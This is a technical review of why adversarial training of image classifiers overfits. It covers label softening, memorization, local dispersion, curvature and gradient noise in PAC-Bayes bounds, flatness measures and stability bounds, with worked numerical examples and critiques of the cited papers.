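They chose λ and the amount of softening on validation images. With λ = 0.8, a perturbed dog image that the first network scores as 60% dog and 40% cat gets a new label of 68% dog and 32% cat. The new labels reduced the fall in AutoAttack accuracy from 5.93 points to 0.25 on CIFAR-10, and from 5.04 to 0.12 on CIFAR-100. Final clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was almost unchanged, at 84.47% compared with 84.91%.

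In ordinary training, label noise is also known to cause double descent, where test error falls, rises and then falls again. Dong and colleagues found this pattern in adversarial training with a wide 28-layer network at a constant learning rate. Its robust test error started to fall again after about 1,000 epochs. In a medium-sized network, robust test error only fell and then rose, and in a small one it fell throughout.

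*Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* combines the label explanation with the one about hard images. It proposes that completely certain labels are unsuitable for images near the decision boundary, and that networks memorize these labels late in training. Two networks trained from different random starting points ranked the images by loss similarly (rank correlation 0.85), so difficulty depends largely on the images and the attack. The proposed remedy, temporal ensembling, keeps a running average of the network's past predictions for each image and penalizes departures from it.

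### Do the findings conflict?

Much of the disagreement comes from measuring the loss at different times. Suppose an image has a loss of 2.5 for the first 100 epochs and 0.3 for the next 100. Its average loss is 1.4, while an image that was easy throughout might average 0.3. Liu and colleagues would rank the first image as relatively hard, but Yu and colleagues would count it as a low-loss image after the learning-rate cut. The images that Yu and colleagues found most harmful had gone from high to low loss in this way.

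In *On the Over-Memorization During Natural, Robust and Catastrophic Overfitting*, Lin, Han and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern in ordinary training. Removing images whose loss became low after the cut reduced the generalization gap from 4.84 to 4.42 points, while removing images that were already easy increased it to 5.57. These differences are small. But after they stopped training on the newly fitted images, the loss on those images rose by only about 0.01, so the network kept what it had memorized. In adversarial training, they again saw a sudden jump in the number of confidently fitted images as robust overfitting began.

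Hameed and Buesser (2022), in *Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting*, measured the size of this group. Late in ordinary PGD training, more than 40% of training images had a loss below 0.5, meaning the model assigned the correct class a probability above 61%. With Yu and colleagues' weight perturbation, the share was 20%.

Studies still disagree on whether excluding high-loss examples reduces overfitting. *Exploring Memorization* greatly reduced overfitting with co-teaching, which trains two networks and lets each pick low-loss examples for the other. Yu and colleagues found that removing high-loss images made little difference. The two procedures may have excluded different images, or excluded them for different lengths of time. Images with middling losses could also cause overfitting after the hardest ones are gone.

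The table compares the AutoAttack accuracy of several of these methods on CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer network at 8/255. Plain PGD training gave nearly the same results in all three papers, with best accuracies of 47.35% to 47.99% and final accuracies of 41.42% to 42.08%.

| Method | Source | Best | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight perturbation for low-loss images | *Understanding Robust Overfitting* | 50.70% | 50.32% |
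| Corrected labels | Dong and colleagues | 49.05% | 48.80% |
| Temporal ensembling | *Exploring Memorization* | 50.59% | 49.62% |
| Co-teaching | *Exploring Memorization* | 49.60% | 48.49% |

All four methods work about equally well, although they are based on different explanations. Each keeps the network from becoming confident about some perturbed images late in training, so their success cannot show why that confidence is harmful.

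The explanation based on labels also overlaps with the one based on hard images. Overfitting disappeared when Dong and colleagues trained only on images that an ensemble of networks classified confidently, as it did with Liu and colleagues' easiest images. When Lee and colleagues gave random labels to the 5,000 hardest images, robust test accuracy behaved much as it did with the correct labels, but random labels on the 5,000 easiest images made it decline steadily. The correct labels of the hardest images therefore did little to help the network under attack, even where a person would agree with them.

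To separate the explanations, researchers could group images by their loss before and after the cut, then remove or relabel the same number from each group. If confidence in hard images causes the damage, only changes to the images whose loss falls from high to low should have much effect.

### How the training data change

The network trains on perturbed images that change with its weights, although this report has so far treated difficulty as a property of the original image. Suppose an attacker can shift each coordinate of a linear classifier's input by up to 0.3, and the input is labelled +1. If one weight changes from −0.01 to 0.01, the worst shift in that coordinate flips from +0.3 to −0.3, so a weight change of 0.02 moves the training input by 0.6 in that coordinate.

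*Exploring Memorization* expresses the same problem as a bound on how much the training gradient can change between two sets of weights:

change in adversarial gradient ≤ change in clean gradient + 2εK

where K limits how fast the gradient with respect to the weights changes as the input moves. For a smooth clean loss, the first term vanishes as the two sets of weights come together, but the second does not. Small weight updates can therefore still cause abrupt changes in what the network trains on.

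### Training new networks on frozen perturbations

Tian and Mao tested whether the perturbed data become harder to generalize from as training proceeds. They saved checkpoints from a PGD training run and used each one to attack every training and test image. For each checkpoint, they then trained a new network from random weights on the perturbed training images, with no further attacks, and measured its error on the perturbed test images.

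On CIFAR-10, this error rose from 3.6% at checkpoint 80 to 23.89% at checkpoint 120. On CIFAR-100 it rose from 19% to 48.99%. Both rises coincided with the start of robust overfitting. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, where overfitting began earlier, the error rose from 21.65% at checkpoint 20 to 38.52% at checkpoint 60. On MNIST there was no robust overfitting, and the error stayed low.

Tian and Mao also varied weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every update. Stronger weight decay reduced both the robust generalization gap and the new networks' error, while weaker decay increased both.

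The low starting error on CIFAR-10 suggests that the perturbed images from checkpoint 80 were no harder than clean ones, for which Tian and Mao put the test error of ordinary training at about 4%. A possible reason is that PGD uses the correct label to choose its direction, even for test images, so the perturbation may reveal the label to a new network. The later rise in error could then partly mean that the perturbations reveal the label less clearly, rather than that the images themselves have become harder.

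### Local dispersion

To explain the rise, Tian and Mao measured how much the result of an attack depends on its random starting point. Let Q(x + ρ) be the perturbed image that PGD finds when it starts from image x plus a random perturbation ρ. For two independent starts ρ and ρ′, each uniform within the radius, local dispersion is

γ(x) = E‖Q(x + ρ) − Q(x + ρ′)‖²

γ is zero when every start leads to the same perturbed image, as happens for a linear classifier with nonzero weights after enough PGD steps. The expected squared difference is largest when each coordinate is equally likely to end at +ε or −ε. It is then 2ε² per coordinate, or about 6.0 in total for a CIFAR-10 image at ε = 8/255.

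Tian and Mao prove that, with probability at least 1 − τ, the generalization gap on a frozen dataset is at most

(2β/√m)·√(average γ) + 2β√d·ε/√m + (2B/√m)·(√(log(1/τ)/2) + 1)

Here m is the number of training examples, d is the number of values in an input, β limits how fast the loss changes with the input, and B is the largest possible loss. The average is over an idealized distribution, which the researchers approximate with real test images. The proof treats real images as randomly shifted versions of images whose labels are stable within the radius. If dispersion is low, attacks on two shifted versions of the same image end close together, so a network that fits one attacked version should do well on the other.

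On both CIFAR datasets, average dispersion rose during training along with the error of the new networks. But dispersion's effect on the bound is too small to explain how much the error rose. Since γ is at most 2dε², the first term is at most √2 times the second. With β and B fixed, raising dispersion from zero to its maximum therefore multiplies the bound by less than 2.5, whereas the error on CIFAR-10 grew more than sixfold. A larger upper bound also doesn't mean the gap must grow.

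Meanwhile, the perturbations to the images became smaller on average but varied more between starting points, so the part they had in common must have shrunk. Tian and Mao conjecture that the decision boundary becomes more convoluted as the network memorizes perturbed training images, which sends nearby attacks in different directions.

### Is the growing difficulty a cause?

If that conjecture is right, dispersion could be a symptom of overfitting. The network memorizes images, its boundary becomes irregular, and attacks on it then produce data that are harder for a new network to learn. But the harder data could also make the original network memorize more, in which case dispersion would be part of the cause of overfitting. The weight-decay experiment cannot distinguish these possibilities because weight decay affects both the network and the attacks on it. Tian and Mao describe the link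 as a correlation.

Freezing the attacks at an early checkpoint would not settle the question either, because the network would no longer train against its current weaknesses and could lose robustness for that reason alone.

A better test would change dispersion while keeping the attack equally strong. At each update, PGD could run from several starting points and keep only perturbations with nearly the same loss. One training run would use the perturbations closest together, and a second would use those farthest apart. Both runs would have the same learning rate and start with the same average adversarial loss. If dispersion helps cause the gap, the second run should develop a larger one. If the gaps stay the same although dispersion differs, its rise in ordinary runs is probably a symptom rather than a cause.

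## How do curvature and gradient noise relate to the gap?

Xu and Zhang link robust test loss to the fluctuations that gradient noise causes in the weights. In their account, cutting the learning rate makes the weights fluctuate less, which at first improves test robustness. But the cut also lets the weights move into more sharply curved regions of the loss, and Xu and Zhang argue that this growing curvature later undoes the improvement.

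### Treating the weights as a distribution

Training runs that differ only in their random choice of batches have slightly different weights after 120 epochs. Xu and Zhang call the distribution of these weights across runs the posterior, Q. They compare it with a prior, P, a distribution fixed before anyone looks at the training data.

A PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") limits the average loss of networks drawn from Q:

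average robust loss on new data ≤ average robust loss on the training set + KL(Q‖P)/β + βC²/(8N) + ln(1/α)/β

Here N is the number of training examples, C is the largest possible loss, and β is a positive constant. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − α over the choice of training set. If Q stays close to a distribution chosen in advance, it cannot have adapted much to the chance features of one training set, so training and test loss should be similar.

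Xu and Zhang set β to √N, which is about 224 for CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images. With C = 10 and α = 0.05, the last two terms add up to only 0.07, so the total depends almost entirely on the average training loss and the divergence from the prior.

### Bias, variance and divergence

To calculate these quantities, Xu and Zhang assume that both distributions are Gaussian and that the training loss is roughly quadratic near a reference point w̃. Consider a single direction in which the loss has slope g and curvature λ at w̃. Let the weight's displacement from w̃ be d + z, where d is the average displacement and z is a fluctuation with mean zero and variance σ². The loss is then about

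L(w̃) + g(d + z) + λ(d + z)²/2

Averaging over z gives

L(w̃) + (gd + λd²/2) + λσ²/2

The part in brackets is the bias, the effect of the average displacement. With g = 1 and λ = 10, the best displacement is −0.1, which lowers the loss by 0.05. The last term is the curvature-weighted variance, the amount the fluctuations add to the loss. Fluctuations with a variance of 0.01 add 0.05 when λ is 10, and 0.2 when λ is 40.

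The divergence in the same direction is

KL = [(μ² + σ²)/σ_P² − 1 − ln(σ²/σ_P²)]/2

where μ is the average weight and σ_P² is the variance of the prior, which is centred on zero. The divergence is large if training has moved the average far from zero, or if the weights spread much more widely or narrowly than the prior does. The logarithm penalizes a very narrow distribution.

The full bound is the sum of the contributions from all directions, plus a remainder for any part of the loss that is not quadratic. Xu and Zhang estimate the main terms separately at every epoch, whereas most earlier bounds describe one finished network.

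### How the learning rate controls the fluctuations

Take one direction again and leave out momentum for now. If z is the distance from the bottom of the quadratic bowl, one update changes it to

z′ = (1 − ηλ)z − ηξ

The slope pulls the weight towards the bottom, while the gradient noise ξ pushes it around. Let γ be the variance of that noise. Once the spread stops changing, σ² = (1 − ηλ)²σ² + η²γ, which gives λσ² = ηγ/(2 − ηλ). With momentum κ, the corresponding formula is

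λσ² = [η/(1 − κ)]γ / [2 − ηλ/(1 + κ)]

This requires λ to stay below 2(1 + κ)/η. Above that limit, the weight overshoots the bottom by more and more, so its fluctuations never settle. With κ = 0.9, the limit is 38 at a learning rate of 0.1, 380 at 0.01 and 3,800 at 0.001. Xu and Zhang propose that the high initial rate keeps the network out of sharply curved regions, and that each cut lets it enter more of them.

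For λ = 10 and γ = 1, cutting the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 lowers λσ² from about 0.68 to 0.051. The change is not instantaneous, because the weights keep the spread and velocity they had before the cut. To follow the transition, Xu and Zhang track the covariance matrix Ω of displacement and velocity. For one direction, each update gives

Ωₖ₊₁ = AΩₖAᵀ + γGGᵀ

where A has the rows (1 − ηλ, −ηκ) and (λ, κ), and G is the column (−η, 1). The first term carries existing fluctuations forward, and the second adds the noise of a new batch.

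In the example, λσ² falls to 0.61 after one update and 0.057 after five. The old velocity then makes it rebound to about 0.27 after ten, and it settles near 0.051 within about 50 updates, or about an eighth of an epoch (391 updates at a batch size of 128). In a direction with a curvature of only 0.01, the excess variance takes about 500 updates to shrink by nearly two thirds.

The average position has a similar recursion, with the gradient in place of the noise. Xu and Zhang use both recursions after each cut and return to the settled formulas once the two sets of results agree to within 5% for three epochs.

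### Measurements on CIFAR-10

Xu and Zhang measured curvature and noise during their standard and adversarial runs. They added a third run, with the same architecture and schedule, that used adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), which perturbs the weights as well as the inputs to increase the loss.

After each epoch, they estimated the twenty largest eigenvalues of the Hessian by power iteration. This method repeatedly multiplies a random direction by the Hessian until the direction of greatest curvature dominates, then repeats the process at right angles to the directions already found. Software can compute each product without storing the full matrix. To estimate γ, they computed the gradients of 128 batches and measured how much these varied along each of the twenty directions. They used the clean loss for standard training and the loss under PGD for the other two methods.

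| Method | At a learning rate of 0.01 | At a learning rate of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | Curvature rises | Curvature and noise fall almost to zero |
| Adversarial training | Top eigenvalues rise about fourfold and noise variance doubles | Curvature remains very high and keeps rising |
| AWP | Curvature and noise grow much less | Growth remains limited |

The increases in curvature under adversarial training coincide with the decline in test robustness. In the standard run, however, curvature collapsed just when the stability limit rose to 3,800, so a low learning rate allows high curvature but does not cause it.

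AWP controlled the curvature-weighted variance better, and Xu and Zhang attribute its improved robust generalization to this. It also left the robust training loss higher, and the bias terms gradually moved apart. Xu and Zhang suspect that AWP penalizes curvature too heavily, and suggest that future methods penalize only some directions. But a network that fits its training images less closely often has a smaller gap anyway, so this comparison cannot establish that lower curvature caused the improvement.

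### Does fitting attacked images require high curvature?

Xu and Zhang also offer a theoretical reason for the rise in curvature under adversarial training. For a small ℓ2 attack, the robust loss of one example is approximately

clean loss + ε‖∇ₓℓ‖

where ∇ₓℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Differentiating twice with respect to the weights adds a term to the clean curvature. Along a weight direction v, this term is ε‖Jv‖²/‖∇ₓℓ‖, where J describes how the input gradient changes with the weights. The term is never negative, and it can grow as adversarial training shrinks the input gradient in the denominator.

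The argument is weaker for the ℓ∞ attacks used in the experiments, because the extra term then involves only input coordinates whose gradient is exactly zero, and a typical image may have none. The derivation also drops other terms as negligible.

The derivation also assumes that, near a good fit, the first derivative of the loss with respect to the network's output is negligible compared with the second. For two classes and a correct-class probability of p, these derivatives have sizes 1 − p and p(1 − p). At p = 0.99 they are 0.01 and 0.0099, so the first is not negligible. The derivation suggests how adversarial training could raise curvature, but it doesn't prove that a low robust training loss requires higher curvature.

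### Curvature or noise?

The variance formula can separate the effects of curvature and noise. The table continues the example with κ = 0.9 and applies the changes measured between epochs 100 and 150, when λ quadrupled and γ doubled. The starting values are illustrative.

| Stage | η | λ | γ | σ² | λσ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 0.1 | 10 | 1 | 0.0679 | 0.679 |
| After the cut | 0.01 | 10 | 1 | 0.0051 | 0.051 |
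| Only curvature rises | 0.01 | 40 | 1 | 0.0014 | 0.056 |
| Only noise rises | 0.01 | 10 | 2 | 0.0103 | 0.103 |
| Both rise | 0.01 | 40 | 2 | 0.0028 | 0.112 |

Noise causes nearly all of the increase. Raising the curvature fourfold increases λσ² by only 9%, because higher curvature also keeps the weights closer to the minimum, which reduces their variance by almost the same factor.

Curvature matters more near the stability limit, but the measured rise is unlikely to bring the network that close. If every eigenvalue was below 38 before the cut, a fourfold rise would leave them all below 152, well short of the new limit of 380. Even a rise from 38 to 152 would increase λσ² by 50%, half as much as doubling the noise would.

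This weakens the paper's emphasis on sharpening. Xu and Zhang write that rising eigenvalues eventually increase the variance term, but by their own formula, most of the increase comes from gradient noise. Curvature could still have an indirect effect, for instance if sharper regions also produced noisier gradients.

Even after both changes, λσ² is only a sixth of its level before the cut. The next cut, to 0.001, would lower it again to about 0.010, yet robust test error in Xu and Zhang's adversarial run rose further after the second cut. The variance term alone therefore cannot explain how robust test error changed over the whole run.

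There is also a problem with using this term to explain the gap. The curvature-weighted variance is part of the average training loss in the bound. A saved checkpoint is one draw from Q, so its measured training loss already includes the cost of typical fluctuations. Subtracting the average training loss from both sides leaves

average gap ≤ KL(Q‖P)/β + βC²/(8N) + ln(1/α)/β

A rise in the variance term can raise the bound on test loss, but it would raise the training loss equally. In this bound, only the divergence can let the gap widen during training. The divergence's logarithmic part jumps at each cut, when the weights contract, which fits a sudden widening there. But Xu and Zhang found that this part stayed roughly constant between cuts, while test robustness steadily declined. The actual gap can still grow while staying below the bound, so curvature may matter in some way that the bound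 doesn't describe.

### Other datasets, schedules and batch sizes

The appendix repeats the measurements in other settings. On CIFAR-100, the largest eigenvalues and the gradient noise along the corresponding eigenvectors were much greater than on CIFAR-10. On SVHN, they were smaller and changed more smoothly. Increasing the perturbation radius raised both quantities and made robust test performance worse.

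Xu and Zhang suggest that harder tasks and stronger attacks leave more training images near the decision boundary, and that these images produce sharper curvature and more variable gradients. This would fit the earlier finding that robust overfitting is mild at small radii, but it also means task difficulty could cause both the curvature and the gap.

The patterns were broadly similar with a wide 34-layer network, with TRADES, and on Imagenette, a set of larger photographs. When the learning rate was cut once, to 0.01, curvature and noise rose more mildly afterwards. When it was cut a hundredfold at both epoch 100 and epoch 150, the variance and logarithmic terms changed abruptly at each cut.

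Adding unlabelled images improved robust test performance but lowered curvature less consistently than AWP did. Robust generalization can therefore improve without the low curvature found under AWP.

Changing the batch size is the most direct test of the variance explanation, since doubling it at fixed weights roughly halves the noise variance. Across batches of 64, 128 and 256 images, curvature stayed fairly similar while the noise changed greatly. Larger batches had less noise and so should have had a lower curvature-weighted variance, but their test robustness deteriorated more late in training.

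Xu and Zhang explain this result through the logarithmic term. Less noise makes Q narrower, which increases its divergence from the prior. This explanation is consistent with the bound, but it reverses the role of noise. In the account of a single run, the damage accompanies rising noise, which increases the variance term, whereas across batch sizes it accompanies too little noise, which narrows the distribution. Which effect dominates the bound depends on all directions in weight space, so measuring twenty of them cannot determine it.

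Increasing the batch size only after the first cut would be a cleaner test. This would reduce gradient noise from that point, which should lessen the late decline if rising noise causes it. If the narrower distribution causes the decline, the same change should make it worse.

### Do the assumptions hold?

A single Gaussian describes the weights poorly if different runs end in separate regions. Xu and Zhang extend the bound to a mixture of Gaussians, one for each region, but they measure only one run at a time.

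The quadratic approximation is harder to justify for adversarial training because the best attack can switch abruptly as the weights change, which puts kinks in the loss surface. Xu and Zhang's estimate of the Hessian leaves out second-order effects of the weights on the attack, so the measured curvature misses part of the moving-target problem described in the previous section. They also exclude directions of negative curvature because the variance formula requires positive curvature.

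To treat each direction separately, the theory assumes that the Hessian and the noise covariance commute, meaning that they share a set of eigenvectors. Within the twenty measured directions, this assumption held approximately throughout adversarial training and AWP, but often failed late in standard training. The collapse of curvature in the standard run was measured directly, so it does not depend on the assumption, but the variance estimated for the same epochs does.

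The main plots also leave out several terms of the bound. One of them, σ²/(2βσ_P²), is equivalent to adding about 9 to every eigenvalue. When Xu and Zhang included it, the overall trends on CIFAR-10 did not change, but it could still matter in directions of moderate curvature. Including it in the worked example shrinks the later rise from 118% to 40%, and raising the curvature alone now lowers the total by 30%.

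Finally, the bound as stated requires a loss with a maximum value, which cross-entropy lacks. One can clip the loss or use a related theorem for unbounded losses, which changes the constants.

### A diagnostic rather than a tight bound

Twenty directions are very few for a network with millions of weights. Xu and Zhang prove that changes in the largest directions approximate changes in the full logarithmic term if the variances in all other directions stay nearly constant. This condition fails at a learning-rate cut, because the settled variance falls about tenfold in most directions.

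Such a fall adds ln(10)/(2β), or about 0.005, to the logarithmic part of the bound for each direction. If a million directions contracted this much, that part would grow by about 5,000. For comparison, a network that gives ten classes equal probabilities has a loss of 2.3. The full bound could therefore be far too large to predict test loss even if every assumption held.

Xu and Zhang use the twenty-direction sums to follow how curvature, noise and contraction change over time, and do not present them as calibrated bounds. The measurements are useful for this purpose because they show that standard and adversarial training diverge sharply after the second cut. They do not determine how much of the robust generalization gap comes from each quantity.

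### Flat regions can contain wrong answers

A long-standing hypothesis is that networks in flatter regions of the loss are more robust. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, tested this idea with a measure called relative sharpness. For the last layer of a classifier and one input, it equals

‖w‖² · ‖φ‖² · Σ pⱼ(1 − pⱼ)

where w is the layer's weight matrix, φ is the set of features it receives, and pⱼ is the probability it gives to class j. With two classes, the sum is 0.5 when both probabilities are 0.5, and about 0.02 when they are 0.99 and 0.01. The correct label does not appear in the formula, so a confident mistake can be as flat as a confident correct answer.

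This happened in practice when they attacked standard CIFAR-10 networks with PGD. Relative sharpness rose to a peak near the decision boundary, then fell almost to zero while the loss kept growing. The attack had moved the images into flat regions where the network misclassified them with high confidence.

The researchers also multiplied the last layer's weights by 100, which leaves the predicted classes unchanged. Relative sharpness fell, and accuracy under PGD rose from 0% to 93%. But every adversarial example found against the original network still fooled the rescaled one. PGD had failed only because the flatter loss no longer provided a useful gradient. Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack in response to this same failure.

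Rescaling also limits the claim that a low robust training loss requires high curvature. If a network withstands every permitted attack on its training set, multiplying its last layer by a large enough constant would bring both its robust training loss and its curvature close to zero. Real networks rarely fit attacked images that well, so high curvature may accompany their training without being necessary for a low loss.

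Confidence may also explain part of the contrast between standard and adversarial training. Late in standard training, a network gives most training images the correct label with near certainty, which makes the loss flat. An adversarially trained network remains unsure about many attacked images. Walter and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network had slightly higher sharpness than an ordinary one (about 1.0 compared with 0.6), even though its loss stayed stable over much larger input changes. They attribute the difference mainly to its lower confidence.

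### A disputed guarantee

Flatness did not ensure robustness in these experiments, but Walter and colleagues also derived a limited guarantee that, near a training example, low relative sharpness should restrict how much a small input change can raise the loss. *When a Flatness Proxy Is Not a Function* (Opazo, 2026) showed that the derivation drops a term it needs. At a minimum of the average training loss, the gradients of individual examples can cancel even when none of them is zero.

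Three identical inputs are enough to violate the published bound. Suppose each input is x = 1, with two labelled 1 and one labelled 0. The best classifier gives label 1 a probability of 2/3, which makes the average gradient zero, but changing x to 0.99 still raises the loss of an example labelled 1 by 0.0023. The bound allows a rise of only 0.000011, less than a two-hundredth of the actual rise.

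The missing term matters in trained networks too. In five CIFAR-10 networks, Opazo perturbed the last-layer features of 2,048 test images in the direction that raises the loss. For perturbations of up to 0.3% of the features' length, the loss rose by more than the quadratic term for every image in every network.

A corrected bound restores the missing slope:

rise in loss ≤ ‖d‖ · ‖g‖ + D²‖d‖²/8

Here d is the change in the features, g is the gradient of the loss with respect to them, and D is the largest distance between the weight vectors of two classes. The slope must therefore be small as well as the curvature. To apply this bound to changes in the image, we need a separate limit on how much the features can move.

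Opazo found another problem with relative sharpness. Adding the same vector to every class's weights shifts every class's score by the same amount, so the probabilities don't change, but it can make the measure arbitrarily large. Subtracting the average weight vector from each class's weights removes this ambiguity. These criticisms undermine the positive guarantee, but not the evidence that confidently wrong answers can lie in flat regions.

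### Does flatness predict the gap?

Even without a guarantee, flatness could be a useful statistical predictor. In *Relating Adversarially Robust Generalization to Flat Minima*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2021) measured how much the robust loss changes when the weights move a small distance relative to the size of each layer. They found that the loss became less flat as robust overfitting set in. They also warned against expecting the flatness of the clean loss to predict robustness.

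A much broader comparison gave mixed results. In *Fantastic Robustness Measures*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2023) trained 1,344 CIFAR-10 models with different architectures, training methods, batch sizes and other settings. They compared the robust generalization gap under PGD-10 with a range of measures calculated on the training images. The table gives Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and −1 if they are reversed.

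| Measure | On clean training images | On attacked training images |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated sharpness | −0.07 | −0.22 |
| PAC-Bayes flatness measure | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Size of the gradient with respect to the weights | 0.07 | −0.32 |
| Size of the gradient with respect to the input | −0.42 | −0.34 |
| Average cross-entropy | −0.23 | −0.78 |

Estimated sharpness predicted the gap poorly, and sharper models sometimes had smaller gaps. The PAC-Bayes flatness measure did much better on attacked images. Its correlation with the gap was 0.59, which means that ranking models by the measure and by the gap gives the same order for about 80% of pairs. The study therefore does not show that every flatness measure fails.

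The result for cross-entropy is strong because a model that fits attacked training images badly has a high loss and a high robust training error, which leaves little room for a gap. Some of the other correlations may partly reflect this. But Kim and colleagues report that the size of the input gradient remained informative even when they took average cross-entropy into account.

The correlations also varied greatly with the training setup. When only the batch size changed, the average correlation for estimated sharpness on attacked images was −0.03, with a standard deviation of 0.55. *Position: Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile* (2025) recommends checking whether a measure stays stable under modest changes to training that hardly affect generalization.

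These findings are compatible with a steady rise in curvature during one run. After a learning-rate cut, training loss falls, confidence grows, curvature rises and the gap widens over the same epochs. Loss, confidence or curvature could therefore track the gap within that run and still not correctly rank differently trained models by their gaps. A stricter test of curvature would compare networks with the same robust training loss and similar confidence but different curvature. AWP does not provide that comparison, because it also changes the training loss.

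## Why can longer adversarial training make generalization bounds worse?

The PAC-Bayes bound in the previous section depends on how far the trained weights are from a distribution fixed in advance. Algorithmic stability instead measures how much the trained model depends on any single training example. Bounds based on stability include the number of training steps, and for adversarial training they can keep growing as training continues, no matter how much data there is.

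### From stability to the gap

Suppose we run the same training program on two datasets, S and S′, that contain n examples each and differ in only one. Let A(S) be the weights that training on S produces, and let h(w, z) be the robust loss of weights w on example z. Training is uniformly stable with constant s if, for every such pair of datasets and every z,

E[h(A(S), z) − h(A(S′), z)] ≤ s

where the average is over the random choices made during training.

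It takes two lines to show that s limits the robust generalization gap. Let z′ be a new example, and let S′ be S with its example zᵢ replaced by z′. Averaging over the data as well,

E[h(A(S), zᵢ)] = E[h(A(S′), z′)]

E[h(A(S), z′)] − E[h(A(S), zᵢ)] = E[h(A(S), z′) − h(A(S′), z′)] ≤ s

The first line holds because zᵢ and z′ come from the same distribution, so swapping them does not change the expectation. The left side of the second line is the expected loss on new data minus the expected loss on training data.

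As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out, this argument needs to control only the weights the algorithm selects, not every possible setting. The definition is still very strict, because the same s must cover every pair of datasets and every test example.

### How the attack separates two runs

Xiao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Stability Analysis and Generalization Bounds of Adversarial Training*, calculated s for losses that are convex in the weights. If the loss changes by at most L for each unit of change in the weights, s is at most L times the expected distance between the final weights of the two runs. Both runs start from the same weights and go through their datasets in the same random order, so their weights can diverge for only two reasons.

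Each step has a 1/n chance of using the example that differs. Each gradient has length at most L, so such a step moves the runs apart by at most 2Lη, where η is the learning rate. At all other steps, both runs use the same example. In ordinary training with a smooth convex loss and a small enough η, these steps never increase the distance between the runs. The expected distance after T steps is therefore at most 2LηT/n, a result that Moritz Hardt, Benjamin Recht and Yoram Singer published in 2016.

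In adversarial training, the attack depends on the weights, so the two runs may perturb the same image differently. Both perturbed versions lie within ε of the original and hence within 2ε of each other. As in the bound from *Exploring Memorization*, the two gradients can then differ by an extra ν = 2εK, where K limits the gradient's sensitivity to the input, even when the weights are almost identical. The adversarial loss is therefore not smooth, and each shared step can add ην to the distance, which gives

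expected distance after T steps ≤ ηνT + 2LηT/n

robust generalization gap ≤ L(ηνT + 2LηT/n)

With η = 0.01, T = 10,000, ν = 0.01, L = 1 and n = 50,000, the first term is 1 and the second is 0.004. This T is about 26 epochs on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128 images. Doubling the training set lowers the bound only from 1.004 to 1.002. The first term is the larger one whenever ν exceeds 2L/n, which here is 0.00004.

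Longer training also lowers the training loss, so there is a best time to stop. Xiao and colleagues add a standard limit on the remaining training error, D²/(ηT) + L²η, where D is the distance from the initial weights to the best ones. The total is smallest at

T = D / (η√(Lν + 2L²/n))

If D is 1 in the example above, this is about 1,000 steps. Without the attack's extra term, it would be about 15,800.

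### Does the separation really build up?

An example with one weight shows how a shared step can move two runs apart. The loss |w|/2 has a kink at zero, where its slope jumps from −0.5 to 0.5, so ν is 1. (A linear classifier under attack has similar kinks, because the attack lowers its margin by ε times the sum of its absolute weights.) With step size η = 0.01, runs at 0.001 and −0.001 move to −0.004 and 0.004, so the distance between them grows from 0.002 to 0.008. The next step returns them to 0.001 and −0.001, and the cycle repeats. The distance therefore never exceeds 0.008, although the bound allows it to grow by 100 over 10,000 steps.

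With many weights, the distance between the two runs can keep growing. Xiao and colleagues constructed a convex loss for which one run never moves while the other takes each step along a new coordinate axis. Steps at right angles add up to a distance proportional to √T instead of T, so the runs end up at least on the order of ην√T + LηT/n apart. In the numerical example, ην√T is 0.01, a hundredth of the upper bound's first term. This lower bound also concerns the distance between weights for a specially designed loss, so it doesn't prove that a real network's gap must grow.

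The growth also depends on the shape of the loss. If the loss curves upward by at least γ in every direction, each step also pulls the runs together. The distance then stays below ν/γ + 2L/(γn), so longer training no longer makes the bound worse, though more data still cannot remove the first term. This result does not cover deep networks, because their losses are not convex. Xiao and colleagues' bound for the non-convex case assumes a learning rate that shrinks in proportion to 1/t, unlike the usual schedules.

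### Bounds with and without the perturbation radius

Xing, Song and Cheng (2021), in *On the Algorithmic Stability of Adversarial Training*, had already traced the poor stability of adversarial training to its non-smooth loss. Apart from constant factors, their upper bound on the distance is

Lη√T + LηT/n

In the numerical example, Lη√T is also 1. Quadrupling the number of steps doubles this term but quadruples ηνT, so Xing and colleagues' bound is better for long runs. But their bound doesn't contain ε, so it doesn't shrink to the bound for ordinary training as the radius approaches zero.

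Xing and colleagues also proved a lower bound that grows with √T using a smooth clean loss, so the attack alone can create the instability. Very small steps would restore a good guarantee, for example T = n² steps at a learning rate of η = 1/n^1.5. For 50,000 images, this means 2.5 billion steps at a learning rate of about 0.00000009, which the researchers consider impractical.

*Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training* replaces the worst pair of datasets with an average over datasets. For convex losses, the bound then depends on the variance of the gradients and on how good the initial weights are. These quantities improve the part of the bound divided by n, but the term LηνT remains. In the paper's experiments, the measured gap was already large at a radius of 2/255 and kept growing up to 8/255. The gap and the bound therefore move in the same direction, though their sizes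 may not match.

### Training methods that remove the extra term

The extra term comes from kinks in the loss, so one remedy is to keep the weights away from them. Xing and colleagues add Gaussian noise to the weights and the data before each attack. For linear regression and some linear classifiers, they prove that the noisy weights are very unlikely to be close to a kink, which improves stability if the learning rate is small enough.

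Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond*, smooth the loss with a tool called the Moreau envelope. Their method keeps a second set of weights, u, and alternates between two updates:

w ← approximate minimizer of [average robust loss + (p/2)‖w − u‖²]

u ← τu + (1 − τ)w

The penalty keeps w close to u, so replacing one training example moves the exact minimizer by at most 2L/(np) in the convex case. It also smooths the kinks in the function that u minimizes. For the loss |w|/2 with p = 1, that function is u²/2 near zero, so with a step size of 0.01, two runs at 0.001 and −0.001 move slightly closer together instead of crossing over.

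If the first update is accurate enough, the whole bound falls in proportion to 1/n. The proof extends to losses with limited downward curvature if p is larger than that limit. In a test with an ℓ1 loss and ten-dimensional Gaussian data, the gap approached zero under the new method but not under SGD as the sample grew from 10 to 100,000.

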